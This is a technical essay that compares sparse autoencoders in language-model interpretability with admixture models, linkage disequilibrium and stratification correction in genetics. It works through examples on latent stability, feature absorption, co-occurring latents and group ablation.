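6. Set κ and all the α's to 1. The logarithms disappear, and since s is the sum of the strengths, what remains is

‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² + β(f₁ + … + f_K)

Multiplying this by 2σ² gives the SAE's objective, with the penalty λ equal to 2σ²β. SAEs that keep a fixed number of latents active need a separate argument, in which a hard limit on the number of active topics replaces the penalty.

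The algebra is right, but the assumptions conflict because step 4 requires a large κ and step 6 sets κ to 1. In a document that is half about sport and half about politics, each topic would typically supply 45–55% of the strength if κ were 100. If κ were 1, one of the two would supply more than 90% of it in 41% of cases, so the strengths would be a poor guide to the document's mix.

Setting the α's to 1 also makes every mix of topics equally likely, and most mixes aren't sparse. With 3,072 topics, the number of latents in the SAEs that Girrbach and Akata tested, a typical document would contain some of every topic, and its largest share would average about 0.3%. The model in step 6 therefore doesn't describe documents with a few clear themes. An SAE produces sparse answers because it approximates the single most probable explanation, in which many strengths are exactly zero.

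The same objective also follows from a much simpler assumption that involves no mix of topics, namely that each latent's strength is drawn independently from an exponential distribution. The derivation therefore allows an SAE to be read as a topic model but does not require it.

### Themes or controls

Girrbach and Akata argue from their derivation that latents are themes that combine to explain a vector, rather than directions that researchers can use individually to steer a model. They think this explains why SAEs have given disappointing results in several steering studies.

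Their experiments support the first half of the claim. They trained SAEs on vectors that each summarise a whole text or image, learned which words went with each latent, and merged the latents into between 50 and 500 topics. To measure how coherent the topics were, they gave a language model five of a topic's most typical words and one from a different topic, and asked it to find the intruder. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time. On five collections of text, the model found the intruder 54% of the time with 50 SAE topics, compared with 45% for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. The SAE topics were slightly less varied than those of one other model.

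None of these experiments involved steering, and the derivation can't show whether changing a latent will have the intended effect, because the SAE's objective depends only on how well it reconstructs activations, not on the network's output.

Some latents seem to work as both themes and controls. Bricken and colleagues found one that was active on base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, and that made the network more likely to produce base64 next. They argued that every latent they found could be interpreted both as a response to the input and as an action on the output. But their network had only one layer, so its latents affected the output almost directly. In a deeper network, later layers can change or cancel the effect, so researchers have to test each latent by intervening on it.

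### Shares and strengths

Admixture proportions sum to one because the model assigns every part of a person's genome to some population, so more ancestry from one population means less from the others. The strengths of an SAE's latents don't have to sum to a fixed total. A token can strongly activate the "French text" latent without weakening the "animal" latent, and if every strength doubles, the reconstruction (apart from the offset) doubles in length.

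Dividing the strengths by their total would turn them into shares, as Girrbach and Akata do to interpret latents as topics. But this discards the overall strength, which may matter to the network. It also makes a latent look weaker when unrelated latents are stronger. If "French text" has a strength of 3 in two tokens, and the other latents total 1 in the first and 9 in the second, its share falls from 75% to 25%.

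Admixture models also have far fewer factors than SAEs. Geneticists rarely use more than a couple of dozen ancestral populations, and they estimate each person's fractions from thousands of SNPs or more. These few factors can't come close to reproducing every genotype, so they have to capture what many people share. An SAE usually has so many latents that it could reproduce any activation perfectly if enough were active, so only the limit on active latents forces it to learn recurring patterns.

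The admixture model also predicts how much a person's count at a SNP should vary around its expected value. If the expected count is 1.38, the variance should be 2 × 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.43. A much larger variance across many such SNPs would indicate that the model was wrong. An SAE makes no comparable prediction about its reconstruction error, so we can't tell from the size of the error whether the dictionary is complete.

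### Choosing K and choosing a dictionary size

Pritchard and colleagues called inferring the number of populations, K, "notoriously difficult", and offered only a rough method they described as ad hoc. *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots* (Lawson, van Dorp and Falush, 2018) argues that real data never have a true K. People may differ gradually across a region, leaving no separate populations to count. Groups may contain smaller groups, and populations may have split and mixed several times. It is more useful to ask whether a given K is a good enough approximation for the purpose.

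Engelhardt and Stephens give an example in which two choices for the number of factors are equally defensible. They took 20 people from each of five evenly spaced places along their simulated line. With two factors, sparse factor analysis arranged the five groups in order between the two ends, which shows how the groups are related. With five, it gave each group its own factor, which shows that they are distinct.

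A K that is too small for the sample can also produce absurd results. Lawson and colleagues describe an analysis by Friedlaender and colleagues that included many Melanesian populations, some East Asian ones and a single European one, the French. STRUCTURE modelled the French as a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians for every K from 2 to 9, and assigned them a population of their own only at K = 10. As with the smallest groups in Elhaik's plots, there were too few French people for a separate population to explain much of the variation. Wang notes that when samples are very uneven, STRUCTURE's default settings can also split a large group in two while merging several small ones.

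Geneticists often compare several values of K, and *GENOVIS*, a 2026 plotting package, lists this as one use of its ancestry charts. Lawson and colleagues warn that such comparisons also make it easier for researchers to find support for what they already believe.

Dictionary size plays a similar role in an SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same network and found that latents divided as the dictionary grew, which they called feature splitting. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for all base64 text, and the one with 4,096 had three. One of the three responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers did not understand the third at first, but then noticed that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many more for base64.

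Latents from a small dictionary can merge as well as split in a larger one, so the splits don't form a simple tree. A specific latent can also replace a more general one in some cases that the general one should cover. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would recover an ideal set of features, and that smaller ones summarise it. If so, finding the correct number of latents matters less, because researchers can choose a size based on the detail they need.

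That is a reasonable way to think about base64, but the French example suggests that a summary may omit a rare feature and represent it as a combination of common ones. The SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic tests usually omitted rare features. So when a token activates two familiar latents, the network may be representing a third thing that the dictionary lacks.

### Different answers from different starting points

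PCA gives the same answer every time, but admixture models and SAEs start from random values and may reach different solutions. Some of the differences are trivial. STRUCTURE numbers its populations arbitrarily, so the population numbered 1 in one run may be 3 in the next. With five populations, there are 120 ways to number the same solution. The order of an SAE's latents is also arbitrary, so researchers must match the latents of two SAEs before comparing them.

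Other differences are real, because both kinds of program improve their solution step by step and can get stuck at one that no small change will improve, even though a better one exists. Wang warns that this can happen even with 12 people, ten markers and four populations. Engelhardt and Stephens got practically identical results from every starting point on the three continental groups, but on the two square habitats, ADMIXTURE sometimes correctly used four factors for each and sometimes used five for one and three for the other.

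Early results for SAEs were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs from two networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE to the most similar latent in the other, and the median correlation between their activations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the networks' own neurons. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its SAE training runs were robust to the choice of random seed, which sets the starting weights, but it compared only two seeds.

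Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. Paulo and Belrose then matched the latents of one SAE to those of the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether matched by encoder weights or by dictionary direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were.

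Even with nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in another SAE had almost nothing in common with it. Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. SAEs that use the sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, which may partly explain the earlier results. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a definitive list of the features a model uses.

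In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on a middle layer of GPT-2, and counted how often each latent of one SAE had a close match in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test compared only the dictionary directions. Many latents reappeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

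Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random stable latents with removing random unstable ones, taking four times as many unstable latents to compensate for how rarely they were active. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

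Taken together, the unstable latents covered much the same part of activation space in every SAE, so they weren't simply noise. Suppose one SAE has three latents at right angles to each other, and another has a latent that points midway between them. That latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each of the three, so it counts as missing from the first SAE, even though the first SAE can reproduce it exactly by combining all three. Engelhardt and Stephens saw the same thing in genetics, where different runs of sparse factor analysis on data from Europeans produced rotated versions of the same map.

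This explanation probably accounts for only part of the instability. The shared region is large, with an effective size of about 60% of the space's dimensions. A random region of that size would contain about 60% of the variance of evenly scattered directions, so some of the overlap between SAEs is expected by chance. Still, the explanation suggests that when latents change from run to run, the region they span may be safer to interpret than any one of them.

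Repeated runs can also produce a better dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed duplicates, and used those that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, and its latents were more stable. Stability doesn't prove that a latent is a real feature, because every run has the same objective and could produce the same error.

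### Three histories, one plot

Geneticists usually show admixture proportions as a bar plot, with a bar for each person divided into K colours. Lawson and colleagues simulated three different histories of a population, P2, that gave almost identical plots:

- **Recent mixture.** P2 formed from three other populations in the sample, with 50% of its ancestry from P1, 35% from P3 and 15% from P4.
- **An unsampled source.** P2 got half its ancestry from P1 and half from a "ghost" population that nobody had sampled, whose closest relative was P3.
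- **A bottleneck.** P1 and P2 were sister populations, and P1 shrank to a small number of people, so its allele frequencies drifted quickly.

ADMIXTURE modeled P2 as a mixture of P1, P3 and P4 in all three cases, but P2 was such a mixture only in the first. In the second, the model had no ancestral population to represent the ghost, so ADMIXTURE used the ghost's nearest relatives instead. In the third, ADMIXTURE treated P1's unusual frequencies as those of a pure ancestral population, and P2 looked mixed because it shared only some of them.

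Researchers have made this mistake with real people. The Ari of Ethiopia include communities of blacksmiths and cultivators. In ADMIXTURE plots, the blacksmiths appeared to be pure descendants of one ancient population and the cultivators a mixture, so two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins. Van Dorp and colleagues later showed that both groups descend from the same population. The blacksmiths had gone through a bottleneck, probably because other Ari marginalised them.

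To detect such cases, Lawson and colleagues developed a check called badMIXTURE. For each stretch of a person's genome, it finds the closest relative in the sample, then combines the results into a profile of how much of the genome is closest to each population. If the mixture is real, a mixed person's profile should be an average of the ancestral populations' profiles, weighted by the admixture proportions. The check finds the ancestral profiles that fit best and looks for a pattern in the residuals.

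The check works because the three histories predict different amounts of similarity within P2. Under recent mixture, a member of P2 has the same ancestral source as a member of P1 at 50% of positions. Two members of P2 have the same source at only 39.5% of positions (0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15²), so they needn't be especially similar to each other. In the other two histories, members of P2 share ancestors of their own, so they resemble each other more than the mixture predicts.

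A similar check should be possible for SAEs, though Lawson and colleagues don't discuss them. Suppose a group of tokens activates both a "French text" latent and a "contract" latent. The network may be representing two separate properties, or it may have a distinct feature for French contract law that the dictionary lacks. In the second case, the tokens should share something that the two latents don't capture, so their reconstruction errors should tend to point in the same direction. A researcher could test this by comparing their errors with those of tokens that activate only one of the two latents.

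## Linkage disequilibrium and latents that fire together

Admixture models assume that SNPs are independent within each ancestral population. Neighbouring SNPs violate this assumption because people inherit DNA in long stretches. Geneticists call any statistical association between variants at different positions linkage disequilibrium (LD). SAE latents can also be associated, as they often fire (have a strength above zero) on the same tokens. The same formulas measure both kinds of association.

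### Measuring linkage disequilibrium

A haplotype is the sequence of variants that a single chromosome carries. Suppose 40% of chromosomes carry allele A at one SNP, 30% carry allele B at another, and 24% carry both. If the SNPs were independent, only 0.4 × 0.3, or 12%, would carry both. The difference is the coefficient of linkage disequilibrium:

D = p_AB − p_A p_B = 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12

D is hard to compare between pairs of SNPs, because rare alleles can't have a large D even when they always occur together. One solution is to divide D by the largest value it could have at the same allele frequencies:

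D′ = D / D_max

If D is positive, D_max is the smaller of p_A(1 − p_B) and (1 − p_A)p_B. Here the two products are 0.28 and 0.18, so D′ is 0.12/0.18, or 0.67. If D is negative, D_max is the smaller of p_A p_B and (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), and D′ lies between −1 and 0.

The other common measure is

r² = D² / (p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B))

which is 0.29 in this example. As *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium* explains, D is a covariance and r² is a squared correlation. To get the same r², one could write a 1 for each chromosome with the counted allele and a 0 for each one without it, then correlate the two columns.

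D′ and r² can differ widely. A new mutation arises on a single chromosome, so at first every copy of it has the same neighbouring alleles. If the mutation reaches a frequency of 1% and always occurs with an allele whose frequency is 40%, D′ is 1 but r² is only 0.015. This is because D′ is 1 or −1 whenever at least one of the four possible haplotypes is missing, whereas r² is 1 only if two are missing, so that each SNP predicts the other perfectly.

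### How recombination breaks associations

Let c be the probability that a chromosome passed from parent to child carries alleles from different parental copies at the two SNPs. With probability 1 − c, the child receives an intact parental haplotype, which carries both A and B with probability p_AB. Otherwise, the two alleles come from the parent's two separate copies. Under random mating these are independent, so the probability of receiving both alleles is p_A p_B. The new haplotype frequency is therefore

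(1 − c)p_AB + c p_A p_B

Subtracting p_A p_B leaves (1 − c)D. Each generation multiplies D by 1 − c, so after t generations

D_t = (1 − c)ᵗ D₀

For two human SNPs about a million letters apart, c is typically near 0.01, so D halves in about 69 generations, or roughly 2,000 years. At a tenth of that distance, halving takes about 690 generations. SNPs on different chromosomes have a c of 0.5, so their D halves every generation.

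Geneticists can use this regular decay of LD to date past events. *Exact Distribution of Linkage Disequilibrium* mentions that Sved and colleagues used it to estimate when European and African populations diverged. But the formula describes a very large population. In a small one, drift keeps creating new associations while recombination removes old ones.

### Associations without physical linkage

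Two SNPs can be in LD without being anywhere near each other. Take Edwards's two populations again, with allele frequencies of 0.3 and 0.7 at every marker, and suppose that D is zero within each. In a sample drawn equally from both, D is

0.5 × 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04

This holds even for markers on different chromosomes. If the populations merge and mate at random, D between markers on different chromosomes falls below 0.0001 within ten generations, but D between markers with a recombination fraction (c) of 0.01 is still 0.036. A recently mixed population therefore has associations over unusually long distances.

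*Efficient estimation for large-scale linkage disequilibrium patterns of the human genome* measured this effect with three million SNPs. Among Finns, the average LD between SNPs on different chromosomes was about 9% of the average within a chromosome. In a pooled sample from populations around the world, it was 88%.

Selection can also create LD by favouring particular combinations of alleles. *A Consensus Genetic Map for Pinus taeda and Pinus elliottii* looked for this in two sets of pine trees. In one set, no pair of SNPs on different chromosomes had an r² above 0.1 after adjustment for population structure. In the other, 558 pairs exceeded 0.1 after adjustment for kinship, but none reached 0.82, the study's threshold for evidence of selection.

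### Components from linked regions

Linked SNPs can produce principal components that contain little information about ancestry. If every pair among b SNPs has correlation r, the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 1 + (b − 1)r. A small block of strongly correlated SNPs can therefore produce a larger eigenvalue than a weak pattern across the whole genome.

Suppose a table has 100,000 SNPs, and 1,000 of them lie in a region where the typical correlation between SNPs is 0.5. That region alone gives an eigenvalue of about 500. Suppose the sample also contains two groups of equal size. If their F_ST is 0.006, which is typical between northern and southern Europeans, the groups create correlations of about 0.012 between all the SNPs and an eigenvalue of about 1,200. If their F_ST is 0.0005, the eigenvalue is only about 100. The first principal component would therefore reflect the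 groups when F_ST is 0.006, but the linked region when it is 0.0005.

One cause of such regions is an inversion, a stretch of DNA that runs in the opposite direction on some chromosomes. Recombination between the two versions rarely produces a viable chromosome, so people inherit the stretch almost as a single unit. A component that captures it mostly reflects how many inverted copies each person has.

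*Adjusting for principal components can induce collider bias in genome-wide association studies* (Grinde, Browning and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 regions that geneticists often exclude for this reason. The longest covers about 15 million letters of chromosome 6, and another covers 7 million letters of chromosome 8, where there is a common inversion. In the paper's three samples of African Americans, the first principal component had a correlation of at least 0.993 with the share of African ancestry, while later components had almost none. In one sample, the second component mainly reflected variants on chromosomes 6 and 8.

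Other datasets have the same problem. *The Effect of Neutral Recombination Variation on Genome Scans for Selection* cites a study in which four of the first six components reflected local LD. UK Biobank published 40 components for its participants. Privé, Luu and colleagues (2020) found in *Efficient toolkit implementing best practices for principal component analysis* that components 19 to 40 captured LD instead of population structure.

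The affected regions can cover much of the genome. *Natural selection exerted by historical coronavirus epidemic(s)* searched for them in equal numbers of Chinese and British people. Excluding the immune genes on chromosome 6, it found 229 regions covering 218 million letters in the Chinese sample. The British sample had 326 regions covering 519 million letters, about a sixth of the genome.

### Pruning

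The usual remedy is LD pruning, which thins out correlated SNPs before the analysis. *Genome-Wide Association Mapping of Low-Nitrogen Tolerance in Hexaploid Oat* gives typical settings:

1. Take a window of 50 neighbouring SNPs and compute r² for every pair.
2. Wherever a pair has an r² above 0.2, drop one of the two.
3. Move the window along by ten SNPs and repeat.

Pruning reduced 48.4 million SNPs to 3.75 million. The oat researchers used the smaller set only to describe population structure and relatedness. They searched the full set for SNPs associated with the plants' traits, because pruning might have removed one of them.

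Pruning can leave long linked regions partly intact, so Privé and colleagues added a second stage. Their program computes the components from the thinned SNPs, removes any stretches of the genome that contribute unusually heavily to them, and repeats until it finds no more. On UK Biobank, it was still finding new regions after five rounds. Privé and colleagues recommend using only 16 to 18 of the 40 published components to represent population structure.

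Grinde and colleagues found that excluding the 18 known regions did not solve the problem in their samples. Pruning worked better, but the best threshold differed between datasets. They also checked twelve recent articles in a leading genetics journal that used PCA to control for population structure, and only one mentioned excluding regions or pruning.

### The same measures for two latents

To apply these measures to an SAE, replace chromosomes with tokens and alleles with latents that are either on or off. Suppose latent A fires on 200 of 10,000 tokens, latent B fires on 150, and both fire on 90:

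| | B on | B off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| A off | 60 | 9,740 | 9,800 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

If the latents were independent, they would fire together on about three tokens. D is 0.009 − 0.02 × 0.015, or 0.0087. The largest possible D is 0.0147, so D′ is about 0.59, and r² is about 0.26. By the standards of genetic pruning, this pair is correlated enough to remove one of the latents.

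For rare latents, r² stays close to zero even when the association is strongly negative. If A and B never fired together, D′ would be −1 but r² would be only 0.0003. The evidence for a negative association would also be weak, since independent latents with these frequencies would have about a 5% chance of never firing together in 10,000 tokens.

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) measures co-occurrence with several statistics, including the phi coefficient, which is algebraically the same as the LD measure r. The paper compares its results with the organisation of brains, not genomes, so the connection to LD is an inference from the formulas.

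Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B and recorded which latents in a middle layer fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They grouped latents that tended to fire in the same blocks. With two groups, one fired mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split into one for short texts and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Latents in the same group also tended to have similar dictionary directions. Of the five co-occurrence measures they tried, the phi coefficient matched the directions best.

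These groups resemble population structure, with types of document in place of populations. Suppose half the blocks are code and half are prose, and each of two latents appears in 80% of code blocks and 10% of prose blocks. Even if the latents are independent within each type of text, their correlation across all blocks is 0.49. A large correlation across blocks may therefore mean only that both latents are more common in code than in prose. The correlation also depends heavily on whether each row of the data is a block or a token. If the latents fire at random within a block, the same rates give a correlation of only 0.003 across tokens.

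### Direct and indirect associations

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom catalogued groups of co-occurring latents in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. In one group, several latents each represented a day of the week, and another indicated whether the token included a space. When a day latent and the space latent fired together, each fired about half as strongly as the day latent did alone. D doesn't measure this, because it depends only on whether each latent is on.

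The pattern of links within a group may also help distinguish latents for separate properties from latents for competing interpretations of an ambiguous text. Groups that combined separate properties often had one central latent linked to many others. In groups that seemed to represent competing interpretations, nearly all the latents were linked to each other. Clarke and colleagues found exceptions, so this test is tentative.

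An association between two latents may be indirect, because both depend on a third variable. In the example with code and prose, each latent has a correlation of 0.70 with the type of text. The product of these correlations, 0.49, equals the whole correlation between the latents. Once the type of text is known, neither latent helps predict the other. Statisticians use the term "conditional dependence" for an association that remains after accounting for other variables.

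*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) searched for such associations in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The method works roughly like this:

1. For each latent, shortlist others that tend to fire with it.
2. Predict the latent's strength from those on the shortlist, with a penalty that sets most of their coefficients to zero.
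3. Link the latents whose coefficients remain above zero in size.
4. Repeat on resampled data and on data in which any real association has been destroyed, and keep only links that appear more often than chance would explain.

An early trial of this approach on one layer of Gemma 2 27B shows why the last step matters. It used 30 rounds of resampling:

| Rounds in which a link appeared | Links found | Expected by chance |
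|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Some of the most stable links were between latents for possessive pronouns, and others were between latents for forms of the verb "to be". Many of the smallest groups seemed to be duplicates of a single feature.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* reports that the links it found between latents formed compact groups, many with related meanings. Some appeared in general web text and a specialised biology dataset, and others in only one of them. Neither the raw correlations nor the similarity of the dictionary directions explained the links well, so raw correlation is a poor guide to which latents are directly related. The method accounts only for other latents, so linked latents may still be associated indirectly, through something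 the SAE failed to represent.

### Ablating latents as a group

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, tested whether groups of associated latents affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as one asking for China's capital and selected the five strongest latents at each token in each layer. They linked latents in adjacent layers if their strengths had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt. They then discarded latents that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected group as a module.

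Ablating the China module changed the model's top answer from Beijing to Madrid, so it still named a capital but of the wrong country. When Deng and colleagues also strengthened the Nigeria module, the model usually answered as if the question were about Nigeria. They could change the country, the requested fact, or both:

| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
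| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |
| Facts about countries, using one latent per module | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Editing whole modules worked better than editing only their most influential latents. This suggests that the associated latents jointly carry information about a country, but editing more latents also changes the activations more, which could explain the result too. Comparing the modules with random groups of latents of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

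The modules for countries and their facts were fairly specific. After Deng and colleagues ablated them, the model still correctly answered all the questions about other countries and facts, and 93% of the translation questions. The verb modules were less specific, and ablating them cut accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks.

A correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems in such short prompts, because two latents that fire only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. The intervention provides most of the evidence that a module matters. Deng and colleagues chose by hand which modules represented each country or fact, partly by looking at the effects of ablating them.

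### Feature absorption

An SAE can also change the associations between the features it is meant to recover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* discusses feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues (2024) discovered and named. One latent seemed to represent words starting with S but didn't fire on "short". The latent for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter.

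The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to merge features that occur together into one latent. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are features at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 when present. Representing the word "short" with a latent for each feature gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing midway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty is 0.59 lower each time the word occurs.

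Absorption reverses the association. Suppose a general feature is present on 25% of tokens and a specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. Absorption leaves the general latent firing on only the other 20%:

| | General | Specific | Both | D′ | r² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True features | 25% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.16 |
| Latents after absorption | 20% | 5% | 0% | −1 | 0.01 |

A researcher who looked only for latents that fire together would miss the relationship altogether.

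*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that this results from the SAE's objective rather than from a failure of training. If one latent fires only when another does, a small adjustment can always lower that objective, unless the two have identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a latent for dogs and a latent for labradors that fires only alongside it, but it can contain one for labradors and another for all other dogs.

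On the text used for training, the study checked nearly 14 million pairs of latents from a GPT-2 SAE and found none that violated its conditions. Violations appeared when the same SAE was run on French, German or computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

Training removes pairs in which one latent fires only with the other, but allows pairs that never fire together. In genetics, by contrast, a new mutation starts out nested within an older variant. Geneticists can also swap which allele they count, which changes D′ from 1 to −1 without changing the underlying data. For latents, on and off have different meanings, so the sign matters.

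Making the encoder and decoder share weights prevented absorption in simple synthetic tests. But SAEs with shared weights still seemed to mix features when trained on Gemma 2 2B, or on synthetic data with more features than the SAE had latents.

SAEs can also create dependence between latents when a feature needs more than one dimension. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that giving each latent a single direction causes such features to split. For example, the values of a feature such as the time of day may lie on a circle. If only one latent can fire at a time, the SAE needs 32 latents to keep the error below 10% of the circle's radius. These latents would never fire together, even though they all describe one feature. If the SAE instead combined neighbouring latents, those neighbours would often fire together,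 so the sign of the association would depend on the SAE rather than on the feature.

### Where the parallel fails

SNPs have positions on chromosomes, and LD usually weakens with distance, so geneticists can recognise unusual associations. A high r² between SNPs on different chromosomes, for example, suggests population mixing, selection or an error. Latents have no such order, so although a computer can check all 134 million pairs in an SAE with 16,384 latents, we don't know which pairs should be independent. The closest equivalent to a short distance is similarity between dictionary directions, which predicts association only loosely.

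Latents also don't undergo recombination, so their associations don't decay over generations and D can't be used to estimate how old an association is. More text of the same kind only makes the estimate of D more precise, and the gain is smaller than the number of tokens suggests because successive tokens are related. A different mixture of texts can change the true value of D.

The cause of an association is therefore harder to infer from its pattern. It may come from the text, as when two topics often appear in the same documents. It may come from the model's computation, if a latent in one layer helps to activate another in a later layer. Or the SAE may have created it by splitting a feature. Each possibility suggests a different test:

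- **Text.** Measure the association again within one type of document, or in prompts written to contain one property without the other.
- **Computation.** Change the earlier latent and see whether the later one responds. This can't work for two latents in the same layer, because the SAE computes both from the same activation.
- **SAE.** Train another SAE with a different starting point, size or design. An association that disappears probably depended on the first SAE. One that persists could still be an artefact, since absorption follows from the training objective itself.

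### What pruning latents would gain and lose

If an SAE splits one feature into many latents that fire together, PCA on the latents gives that feature too much weight, just as it does with an inversion. Pruning would reduce this excess weight and leave fewer latents to inspect. The number remaining would also be a better guide to how many separate properties the SAE has found.

Privé and colleagues' check would be harder to adapt. In genetics, a component that depends on a few short stretches of the genome is suspicious, because ancestry affects SNPs throughout the genome. A component that depends on a few latents might reflect a split feature, but it might equally reflect a real property that only a few latents represent, such as whether the text is in French.

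Pruning would also discard more information than it does in genetics. A geneticist studying ancestry can drop a SNP because thousands of others carry the same information. In the example with 10,000 tokens, dropping latent B would lose the record of the 60 tokens on which B fired without A. A linear prediction from A's on-off state would explain only 26% of the variance in B's. And if B were the only latent for a rare property, the rest of the table might not reveal that property.

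Pruning by r² would miss absorption too, because the two latents in the absorption table have an r² of only 0.01. It could also make interventions worse, because a researcher who ablated only the latent kept after pruning would leave active the correlated latents that were discarded, and the model could still use them.

The oat researchers' use of both a pruned set and a full set seems a sensible precedent for latents. A pruned set could describe the broad structure of a dataset, and the full set could be used to test particular latents. Where several latents seem to share a feature, ablating them together, as Deng and colleagues did, avoids having to choose one to represent the rest.

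## Confounding by group membership

Population structure creates associations between SNPs on different chromosomes, and it can also create one between a SNP and a disease. If people from one group are more likely both to carry an allele and to have the disease, the allele will look like a cause even if it has no effect. Geneticists call this stratification and have several ways to correct for it. A latent can become associated with a label in the same way when a dataset combines texts from different sources.

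### The chopsticks gene

A genome-wide association study tests SNPs across the whole genome, often a million or more, for association with a trait. Many such studies compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls). For each SNP, the researcher can correlate the number of copies of an allele with disease status, written as 1 for cases and 0 for controls. With N people and a correlation of r, the test statistic is

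χ² = Nr²

For a SNP unrelated to the disease, the chi-square statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time. Because a study involves so many tests, geneticists usually require a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which corresponds to a statistic of about 30.

*Beware the chopsticks gene* (Hamer and Sirota, 2000) tells an apocryphal story about a researcher who asks students how often they use chopsticks and then tests their DNA. One marker accounts for nearly half the variation in chopstick use, and the same marker is associated with chopstick use at another university. Two years later, the researcher discovers that the marker belongs to an immune gene whose allele frequencies differ between Asians and Europeans, who also differ in chopstick use for cultural reasons. Repeating the study doesn't reveal the error because the students at the second university differ in the same two ways.

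Hamer and Sirota recommend comparing siblings. Two siblings have the same parents, so a difference in ancestry can't explain why the one with the allele uses chopsticks more. But sibling studies need larger samples. An 80% chance of detecting a variant that explains 5% of a trait's variance, at a p-value of 0.0001, requires DNA from 1,246 people in sibling pairs but only 435 unrelated people.

### Genomic control, components and mixed models

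Genomic control estimates how much stratification has inflated the test statistics overall. Most SNPs have nothing to do with any particular disease, so the median statistic should be about 0.456, its value under chance alone. The inflation factor λ is the observed median divided by 0.456, and the researcher divides every SNP's statistic by λ.

Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006), in *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*, objected that a single factor can't suit every SNP, because some differ much more between populations than others. They proposed a correction based on principal components:

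1. Compute the leading components of the genotype table (ten by default).
2. For each SNP, use people's scores on these components to predict how many copies of the allele each person has, and subtract the prediction.
3. Predict disease status from the scores in the same way, and subtract that prediction too.
4. Correlate what is left of the two. With K components, the statistic is (N − K − 1)r².

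The test checks whether people who carry more copies of a variant than their ancestry predicts are also more likely to have the disease than their ancestry predicts. Including the principal components of ancestry as covariates in a regression does the same thing.

Price and colleagues simulated studies with 500 cases and 500 controls from two populations with an F_ST of 0.01. One population supplied 60% of the cases and 40% of the controls. The table shows how often each method reported an association at p < 0.0001:

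| SNPs | No correction | Genomic control | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, typical difference between populations | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| No effect, frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Real effect on the disease | 51% | 30% | 49% |

Genomic control corrected too little for SNPs with a large difference between populations and too much for those with a real effect. Price and colleagues found the same in data from real European Americans when they tested for association with lactase persistence, the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which is more common in north-western Europe. Outside the chromosome with the lactase gene, the strongest association had a statistic of 45.1. Genomic control reduced it to 31.5, which was still significant, while adjusting for the principal components reduced it to 11.6, which was not.

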